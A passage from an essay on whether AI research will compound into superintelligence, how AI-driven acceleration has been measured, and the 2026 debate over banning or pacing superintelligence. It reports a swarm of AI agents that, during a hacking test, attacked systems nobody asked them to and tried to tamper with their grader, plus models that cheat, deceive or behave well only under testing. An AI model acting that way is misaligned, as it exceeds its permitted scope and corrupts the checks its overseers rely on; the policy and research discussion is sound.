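Toby Ord, replying to a version that MacAskill had posted online in 2019, rejected the starting assumption that all periods are alike. Extinction or permanent lock-in can happen only once and leaves later periods with little to decide, so influence should be concentrated early. A simple way to estimate the chance is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in n periods a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. The chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000 if we count all 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens*, and about 1 in 100 if we count only the 100 or so centuries since farming began. Evidence with a Bayes factor of a hundred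 or two thousand is much easier to find than evidence with a factor of a million, but the starting probability is not very reliable because it changes twentyfold with the choice of start date.

In the journal *Analysis*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen criticised both of MacAskill's arguments and found his definition of influence ambiguous. The definition fits superintelligence badly because it concerns what one person could do with extra money, whereas several companies and governments together decide whether to build superintelligence. In a century when they made that decision, one more donation might change almost nothing.

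MacAskill's argument is about periods rather than acts, so it would not refute the main claim even if it succeeded. If superintelligence is four hundred years away, our time is probably not the hinge of history, but building superintelligence could still be the most consequential thing people ever do. MacAskill now thinks an intelligence explosion may well begin within a decade.

### Harder ideas and a whole economy

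In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far exceed human intelligence. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

His best-documented reason is that good ideas get harder to find. Keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at the same pace took about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Research can also stall while everyone waits for an experiment or a new factory. Physical limits eventually stop any hardware trend. Ability may not grow exponentially even when computing power does. Chess programs, for example, gained strength at a roughly steady rate over decades in which the computers running them became exponentially faster.

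This makes runaway growth harder, but it doesn't rule it out. Chips kept improving for fifty years because companies kept hiring more researchers. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, the research workforce can grow as fast as companies can add computers, which is much faster than universities can train people. Runaway growth then depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

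Magnus Vinding, another philosopher, doubts that "the system that improves itself" is an AI model. In *Reflections on Intelligence*, he argues that the ability to achieve goals belongs to a whole civilisation. Making a modern computer chip takes mines, chemical plants, precision optics, shipping and thousands of firms with their own know-how. That economy has been improving itself for centuries, since better tools help people make better tools. A program that rewrites its own code improves only a small part of that economy, and further progress soon depends on the rest improving too.

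*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* applies a similar idea to learning. It argues that a system needs a supply of problems to become good at solving them, and that most of the ones that matter come from slow and expensive contact with the real world. A data centre full of brilliant researchers would therefore run out of things to learn from. This argument is much more convincing for running a hospital than for designing AI models, because most AI experiments happen on computers.

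Vinding's picture also allows for a feedback loop through the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which produce more capable AI. This loop is slower than the one inside a research department, but it also affects mines and factories.

### Is there an act to choose?

If improvement is this spread out, "building superintelligence" may not be a single act. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2025 piece, *AGI is not a milestone*, that crossing any capability threshold will not bring sudden effects. They contrast AI with the atomic bomb, which either explodes or doesn't. Nobody can point to a day when AI became "general", and they expect the same of any later threshold. Building superintelligence would then take thousands of small steps, such as a new chip order or a customer giving an agent access to their email, and no single one would settle humanity's future.

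This is a good reason not to wait for one dramatic moment, but people can still adopt or refuse a policy about a whole series of steps, even if each step is trivial. Eradicating smallpox took hundreds of millions of injections over many years, yet governments jointly decided on the campaign and could have declined to fund it.

Some of the steps in AI are also large and easy to see, and people have refused some of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked Hugging Face, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Neither event stopped AI progress.

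It is harder to know which steps matter. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research with something like the reproduction number of an epidemic. This number compares how strongly each improvement helps produce the next with how quickly further improvements become more difficult. A small improvement grows from one generation of AI models to the next if the number is above 1, and fades if it is below 1. In the paper's model, the number need not cross 1 at any particular level of capability. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is no milestone, developers could unknowingly pass a point where progress starts to feed itself.

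### What it would take for progress to compound

Whether AI research by AI compounds in this way is largely a factual question, but people often confuse it by using "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In a note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's group of nine economists complain that some people use the phrase for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for research with no humans involved or for faster-than-exponential growth. The group instead asks about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI capabilities would keep growing faster and faster even if nobody added researchers or chips.

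In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, doubling algorithmic efficiency halves the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Each discovery affects later ones through two feedback loops. It directly makes further discoveries easier or harder, and it makes AI systems more capable, so they can help more with research. The researchers measure each link in these loops by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the two results. If the total is below 1, growth slows once people stop adding resources. If it is exactly 1, growth stays exponential, and if it is above 1, growth accelerates without added resources.

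To compare this with data, they rearrange the condition as a product of three numbers:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × extra capability from better algorithms > 1.

The calculation uses a return to research of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both been roughly tripling each year. The last number is about 6.5 when capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle number therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so progress at Anthropic would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

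The actual gain looks smaller. Between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and by the end its engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. On these figures the loop has a little under 60% of the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and think the gain per point has been rising.

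The result depends heavily on the inputs. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of staff, and the economists think it is very likely too high. They cite a METR survey of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those gains, the same formula gives 2% to 4% per point, and the loop would have to be roughly four to seven times stronger. Naam arrives at a similar gap of five to ten times.

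But the return to research could be higher than 1. One estimate in their list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that is right and research resources still triple, the return to research is about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% they calculated. So AI research can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on which published estimate is used.

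Crossing the line would not guarantee a long explosion either. If a program already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can double its speed only once. AI might also speed up some parts of model training but not others, and the slower parts would soon limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They also consider a case close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view, in which AI improves rapidly at tasks that help AI research, such as optimising code, but much more slowly at the broader skills that most of the economy needs.

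### What the measurements show

The most quoted measurement is Anthropic's own index, in which the company used internal records such as Slack messages to rate its research and development on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, for work with no AI involvement, to AL5, for work AI does without a human in the loop. At AL4, Claude "leads", which Mint explains as completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Over 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at AL5.

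Anthropic chose the method, held the data and used its own models to make the ratings. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the tasks Claude leads made up 26% of research time and began to take no time at all, the other 74% would take as long as before, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the usual benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice either. They propose also tracking other quantities, such as the share of a company's research budget that goes to capital.

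Staff surveys are a poor way to measure how much AI helps people work. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

Naam prefers OpenAI's records of how its models did on real research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. They could complete tasks of about 15 minutes 80% of the time, whereas Naam would have expected about four hours from their benchmark scores, though he admits that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable. July's results were no better than the average for the first seven months of 2026. The records are good evidence that AI cannot yet run a research programme alone, but weaker evidence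 about how much it speeds up research, because a model that needs frequent help can still save its user a lot of time.

METR tested how well AI models do unaided research on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that METR estimated each further 1% improvement had taken about 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they contributed little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. By March, people had already found most of the easy improvements in this contest. Such an agent could speed up a newer project a great deal and then stall.

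The newest measurement is evidence against this view. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to training data, compute figures, results from unreleased models and interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own capability index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3. It was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR gave very little weight to staff polls suggesting that the latest model made people up to 12 times faster.

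This is better evidence than the index, because METR measured speed and was free to reach its own conclusions. But Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking it properly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and fast progress appeals to investors, although the company had also told investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

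*Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions another objection, that spending on compute has been growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* relays a similar finding by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, that AI progress has sped up but each further unit of it costs more. Both points are compatible with METR's result. Compute that grows at a constant rate can account for steady progress, but it cannot by itself explain why the pace doubled. Growing compute could still be what sustains the faster pace, though, and acceleration is self-sustaining only if progress would keep speeding up without that growth. A doubling at a company that keeps buying chips therefore shows that AI is helping a lot, but not whether the acceleration is self-sustaining.

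Naam also argued in September that there was no sign yet of faster progress, which now looks wrong for Anthropic at least. The claim was already doubtful in April, when Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. Epoch AI credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People developed that method, so the earlier speed-up is weak evidence on whether AI research compounds.

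Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and METR warns that the index may therefore overstate the real improvement. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why progress might be uneven. An AI system can write many maths problems, keep those whose answers check out, and train the next model on them, but nobody can do the same for judgment about a merger or a peace treaty.

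METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and had no confidence in that conclusion. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, cautions that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Several forecasters moved their predictions earlier after METR's study, though Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of them should have done so months before. He puts the chance that AI fully automates its own research in 2027 at somewhat under half.

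## The case for prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe and wanted

People who want to ban superintelligence often start from the claim that humanity is not ready for it. On this view, a civilisation is mature when its judgement and institutions match its power, and ours has far more power than judgement. The argument doesn't depend on when AI research will start to speed itself up, because someone who thinks that is decades away can still doubt that governments would cope.

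### Power and maturity

The philosopher Hans Jonas made an early version of the argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, which discussed technologies such as genetic engineering. Earlier ethics, he wrote, could concentrate on neighbours and the near future because little that people did had effects beyond them. With modern technology, people's ability to act outgrew their ability to predict the results. Jonas concluded that when forecasts conflict, we should give more weight to the gloomy one, and that nobody may risk humanity's existence to make life better, though leaders may take desperate risks to avert a disaster.

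That exception matters for superintelligence because its supporters disagree about which kind of gamble it is. If its main benefit would be greater wealth, Jonas's rule forbids the risk. If it might prevent an engineered plague that would otherwise kill everyone, it is unclear what the rule implies, and we have to compare probabilities.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compares humanity before an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb. One sensible child can't make the group safe by putting the bomb down, because many others have their own triggers and there is no adult to fetch. In this comparison, humanity's immaturity is mostly a failure to coordinate. Even if nearly all developers are sensible, one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster, so advocates of a ban want laws that bind everybody.

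Toby Ord's *The Precipice* cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people had become powerful without becoming equally wise. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who is strong enough to do lasting damage and pays little attention to the distant future. He wants humanity to first reduce existential risk and keep it low. People could then spend as long as they needed, perhaps centuries, on a "long reflection" about what future would be best, while avoiding irreversible steps. For Ord, maturity also involves knowing what to aim for, because a world that coordinated perfectly could still lock in a bad goal.

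Sagan also inspired the title of *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). Amodei recalls a scene from the film of Sagan's *Contact* in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. He finds it "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. But he wanted limited rules rather than a ban. The rules would impose as little burden as possible while people learned whether the evidence justified stronger ones, and he saw a decent chance that it eventually would. He has since come to favour pacing. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a member of the House of Lords, quotes the same passage about maturity in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* and concludes from it that Britain should lead an international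 pause.

They disagree mainly because Amodei calls the rite of passage "inevitable". Immaturity is a reason to prepare quickly if the power is coming whatever anyone does, but a reason to delay if people can postpone it. The comparison with adolescence favours Amodei, since no teenager can put off growing up, but companies choose when to train a larger model.

### The argument for holding back

Without the metaphors, the case for a temporary ban runs roughly as follows:

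1. Building a superintelligence could do damage that nobody can undo, such as killing everyone or taking control of the future away from people.
2. Making one safe requires research that nobody has finished, and this research takes time.
3. Most of the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it.
4. If people wait, they can still build it later.
5. So they should wait until the research has succeeded and the people at risk have agreed.

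Steps 1 and 4 depend on an asymmetry between the two possible mistakes, since people can end an unnecessary delay but can't undo an extinction. Suppose experts put the risk of catastrophe from building now at 20%, because they think alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 2% risk, or hard, with a 38% risk. If ten years of research would show which it is, people could build in the easy case and hold off in the hard one. The chance of catastrophe from building would fall from 20% to 1%, because they would take the 2% risk only if alignment turned out to be easy, which has a 50% chance. Building first and learning afterwards can't achieve this, because people would already have taken the 20% risk.

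The example assumes that the option remains open after ten years. A careful country loses the option if it waits while a careless one builds, so the example mainly supports joint restraint. People who die during the wait also lose something permanently, and supporters of building soon give this loss a lot of weight.

Consent is a separate reason for restraint, and it would still apply if the risk were well understood. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, complains that nobody building these systems has asked humanity whether this is acceptable. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* likewise objects to a small group of well-funded actors making irreversible decisions for everyone.

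We let people impose some risks on others without asking. We accept that drivers slightly endanger pedestrians, for example, because the risk is small, most people benefit from roads, and elected governments make the traffic laws. Superintelligence is different if the risk is anywhere near the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in the AI Impacts survey. No government can agree to that risk for everyone, either, since American voters who approve a data centre in Texas can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of Nigerians.

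Still, a rule requiring everyone's consent would let any one person block anything, including the ban. A patient who hopes AI will find a cure, for example, hasn't agreed to wait. The consent argument is therefore a better argument for letting some legitimate public process decide than for requiring that process to decide against building superintelligence.

### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

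The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says that safe development depends on progress in safety research, the ability to judge how risky the next step is, and the ability to hold back when necessary. At each stage, developers need enough time to make sure the next systems won't destroy humanity. AI systems that do alignment research would shorten that time but not eliminate it.

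Carlsmith says that people who admit this danger is realistic but still reject restraint are in effect planning "to die" in the scenarios where survival requires restraint. This is slightly unfair, because they may think that attempts at restraint would cause other disasters. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that those disasters have to be weighed too.

Carlsmith argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably delay superintelligence for at least several years. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. On the generous assumption that a safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, someone who counts only the lives of people alive today should favour another year of delay if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.75 percentage points.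 For someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, the threshold is 0.1 points. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve reductions that large for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

Carlsmith's more modest proposal is to "build the brakes", so that people can stop if the evidence gets worse. Someone who thinks the risk is too low to justify stopping today can still support this. Within a country, he would ban developers from taking a dangerous next step until a neutral third party had certified that they met clear safety standards. He compares this with nuclear power and aviation, where regulators approve reactors and aircraft without building any themselves.

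Enforcing a ban can also be dangerous, because an international body strong enough to stop every country's AI projects could abuse its power. This is one of Carlsmith's main worries. He also wants any ban to allow alignment research on real AI systems, and to let further steps be approved once they are safe enough. He thinks deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

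The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

The institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, including the next generation of ordinary models. The 2025 Statement instead calls for a prohibition that applies only to superintelligence and has no time limit.

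About 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, eight Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Signatories came from both sides of US politics, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

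The call for a prohibition drew broad support partly because it left a lot open. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects comments from signatories who seem to want different things. Bengio talks about what it would take "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry calls it "a frontier too far". The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal only requires adequate safety measures and isn't a ban in the usual sense. Fry and Bengio could agree on the first ten years of a prohibition and then disagree about whether to end it.

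The institute published a poll of Americans with the Statement. In it, 64% thought that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation of AI, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. Hardin's account omits the sample size and the wording of the questions. The wording could matter a great deal, because few people will agree to building something before it is safe, even if they have never thought about superintelligence. The institute was also campaigning for the position that most respondents supported.

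Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the results show that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but the figures don't support this. He appears to have counted everyone except the 5% who like the status quo, including people who were unsure and people who want fast development with some regulation. The poll is reasonable evidence that most Americans want more caution than they are getting, but much weaker evidence that they would support a particular ban once they knew its drawbacks.

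### Who would decide that the conditions are met?

The Statement doesn't say who counts as a scientist or how many of them must agree. AI researchers know the technology best, but many of them work for companies that would profit if superintelligence were judged safe. Governments could instead ask an international panel to review the evidence, as they do for climate change. Even then, the panel would need to know what level of risk is acceptable. Bengio wants AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Zvi writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he signed although he doubts anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would accept a very low but nonzero risk.

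Carlsmith points out that an extremely strict standard could itself be dangerous. Suppose researchers have cut the risk from building superintelligence to 1%, and removing the last 1% would take another 50 years. At his rate of 0.1% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of some other existential catastrophe during the wait. If a safe superintelligence would have prevented that catastrophe, waiting for certainty would be the riskier choice.

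Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, doubts that the safety condition makes sense. According to Marketing AI Institute, he asks how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without first building one. He expects governments would have to set up an official project to build it, which would give enormous power to institutions that already have armies and police. Zvi relays the reply that regulators already ban technologies they consider unsafe without controlling them centrally, and that developers can show a design is safe before they build it. Engineers, for example, assess reactors before switching them on, using calculations and tests of the parts.

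How well that reply works depends on whether we can learn much about stronger systems by testing weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think we can't, which is why they expect people to get only one attempt. If they are right, the ban is urgent, but it is very hard to say what evidence should end it. If test results do carry over, scientists could reach a consensus step by step, but then the case for banning the whole enterprise is weaker than the case for checking each step.

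Requiring public buy-in raises the question of whose agreement counts. A vote in Congress would leave out 96% of humanity, and there has never been a worldwide referendum. The public could also reject superintelligence even after scientists agreed it was safe. Most scientists consider approved genetically modified foods as safe as ordinary ones, yet many people still don't want to eat them. Under the Statement, similar opposition to superintelligence could keep it banned indefinitely. Supporters of the consent argument should welcome this, since a right to refuse means little if experts can override it.

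### The calls for a ban in 2026

Politicians began to turn the idea into bills in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill that would prohibit developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to seek an international agreement. The government refused to back the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Backbench bills rarely become law without government support.

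ControlAI, the campaign group that published the MPs' letter, has also shared a draft bill with members of the US Congress. In a September 2026 article for *Time*, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, its founder, Andrea Miotti, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. Earlier that month, Miotti had rejected pacing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, arguing that slowing down would do "nothing" to reduce the threat of extinction. This goes too far if safety research takes time, because slower development leaves more time for it. Miotti would be right only if no realistic amount of extra research could make superintelligence safe, and in that case a ban that lasts until it is safe would never end.

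The American bill is broader than the Statement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders wants a permanent ban and an immediate pause on advanced AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Senate and House versions went to committees, and Sanders plans to revive the legislation in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

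A ban on superintelligence is hard to write into law. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill they sponsor, Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligent if it can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is a much lower standard than greatly outperforming people at essentially everything, and a prosecutor could argue that existing models already meet it.

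The bill also bans any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the sponsors said in September that today's models can automate such research. By that description, the bill would outlaw products people now use. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that a ban on advances in AI would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs and productivity gains.

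Zvi argued in 2025 that a reasonable version of the Statement would barely affect AI development for the next few years. This was easier to believe before METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. To be useful, a ban must apply before a system becomes superintelligent, so it will also cover systems that are valuable and perhaps harmless. In November Casar suggested a shorter bill aimed only at recursive self-improvement. It would leave most uses of AI alone, though someone would still have to define how much help from AI is too much.

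The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, avoids these disputes about conditions by proposing a date. It wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A date is easy to check, but it could arrive before the safety research is finished or long after.

### Would a temporary ban end, and would waiting help?

One reader of Zvi's newsletter asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the Statement's two conditions. If none has, a conditional ban is in effect permanent. If superintelligence is necessary for most of what humanity could achieve, such a ban would itself be an existential catastrophe. But Ball said the "until proven safe" clause worried him, and that he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never be built. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project,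 because he assumed the drafters had meant the clause as a compromise.

Legislators could reduce the risk that a ban becomes permanent by making it expire unless they renewed it, and by stating in advance what test results would let development resume. Most commercial pressure would also favour lifting the ban, because whoever won permission to build could expect enormous profits. Carlsmith doubts that countries could maintain a ban for decades even if they wanted to, since governments change and secret projects would improve their methods. On that view, a ban is more likely to end too early than to last forever. The objection about permanence is much stronger against Sanders's bill, whose ban has no end date.

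Maturity is also hard to measure, because no test shows whether a civilisation is wise. But we can test specific abilities, as a driving examiner does when she checks whether a teenager can control and stop a car. For superintelligence, we could check whether a regulator can halt a training run and confirm that it has stopped, or whether researchers can detect a model that behaves well only during tests. The United States would do badly on the first test, because the Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

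If we decide when to build by checking a list of specific abilities, as this reply suggests, "maturity" adds little except a reminder that the list is long. The list also leaves out what Ord cared about most, which was whether people know what kind of future they want.

Waiting might not make anyone wiser. More than eighty years after the Trinity test, it is hard to argue that the leaders of nuclear powers have better judgement than their predecessors had. If a ban is meant to allow time for moral growth, there is little reason to expect much by any particular date. Safety research is a better reason to wait, because researchers can learn how to control AI systems even if political leaders' judgement does not improve. They would still need funding and models to study, and a ban that also stopped their work would waste much of the time it gained.

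How long the wait should last depends on who does the research. Yudkowsky and Soares think people as intelligent as today's geniuses couldn't solve alignment, so they would use the time to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take well over a decade, since scientists would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the work. He would rather use AI systems as alignment researchers, provided people can make them safe. He expects the first few years of the wait to be the most valuable, because researchers would do the easiest remaining safety work then.

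## The case for building it at a limited pace

Supporters of pacing accept much of the argument for a ban. They agree that safety research needs time to catch up and that competition pushes companies to hurry. But they want to slow development rather than stop it. The best-known supporters run Anthropic and OpenAI, so their companies' actions matter as well as their arguments.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down

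In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. A swarm of OpenAI's agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to tamper with the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that is equally misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

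Amodei proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators about the same access its own employees have, so that others could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of "unchecked" progress. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the other two need rivals or governments to cooperate. Amodei notes that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

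Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He says studying alignment in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can study why and test remedies. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Carlsmith estimates that a two-year delay benefits people alive today, on balance, if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 1.5 percentage points, so the delay would easily be worthwhile if Amodei is right.

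His argument about 2023 works well for laboratory research and less well for everything else. Writing a law on AI testing, training inspectors and securing a company's computers didn't require a 2026 model. A slowdown in 2023 would have left more time for these tasks.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei asked for stronger rules as 2026 went on. In January he wanted limited ones. By June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements. It would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier of capability. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

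1. Companies must assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They must also disclose serious incidents that their models cause.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, must test and audit models. Authorities could block training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk to society.
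3. Companies must admit independent evaluators and give them roughly an employee's access.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company must wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. A regulator could extend the wait.
5. Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of capability without safety and security to match.

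Amodei wants this law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. A careless company that complied with it could still have to pay for the harm it caused.

The waiting period is his answer to recursive self-improvement. It would have only a modest effect today, because a new model already takes months to build and researchers could use the previous one in the meantime. It would matter much more if AI shortened the cycle to weeks. With a 60-day wait, a company could use each new model to help build the next at most six times a year, and with a 90-day wait at most four. In Chalmers's example, where each design cycle takes half as long as the one before, the cycles would stop shrinking at two or three months. But a company could get around the rule by making many improvements, each too small to count as "much more capable", so a regulator would have to add up their effects.

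Amodei still thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't be built safely. Zvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it can be, or how he would find out if he was wrong. Zvi would also like him to say whether he would want a pause that included every relevant party.

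The worry about authoritarian states mostly disappears if they join a pause and can't cheat on it. Amodei's argument for building AI would then rely on its benefits and on his confidence that companies can build it safely. The benefits alone can't settle whether to pause, since a pause would delay them and a catastrophe would destroy them. So his argument depends heavily on his confidence in safety, the part he defends least.

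The fifth principle is also closer to a conditional prohibition than Amodei's rejection of a pause suggests. If no company could make models safe enough at some level of capability, authorities could block all of them at that level. The main differences are that companies could keep building until a regulator stopped them and would not need strong public support to go ahead.

### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

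OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. The company wants limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. OpenAI was more tentative a year earlier, when *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) reported that the company wanted safety studies to inform the decision on whether to slow development at all.

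At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI says this has become harder as models have grown more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman, the company's chief executive, says that monitoring and alignment will limit progress in the short term. He thinks society will soon also have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. He admits that this is a "high-level idea" and not a natural position for him.

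OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, where a lower score is better. Suppose a model reads a passage of three tokens, or pieces of text, and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4.

Now suppose another company's software cuts the same passage into six shorter tokens, and its model also gives the whole passage a probability of 1/64. That model's perplexity is the sixth root of 64, which is 2. Both models predicted the passage equally well, but the one with shorter tokens looks twice as good.

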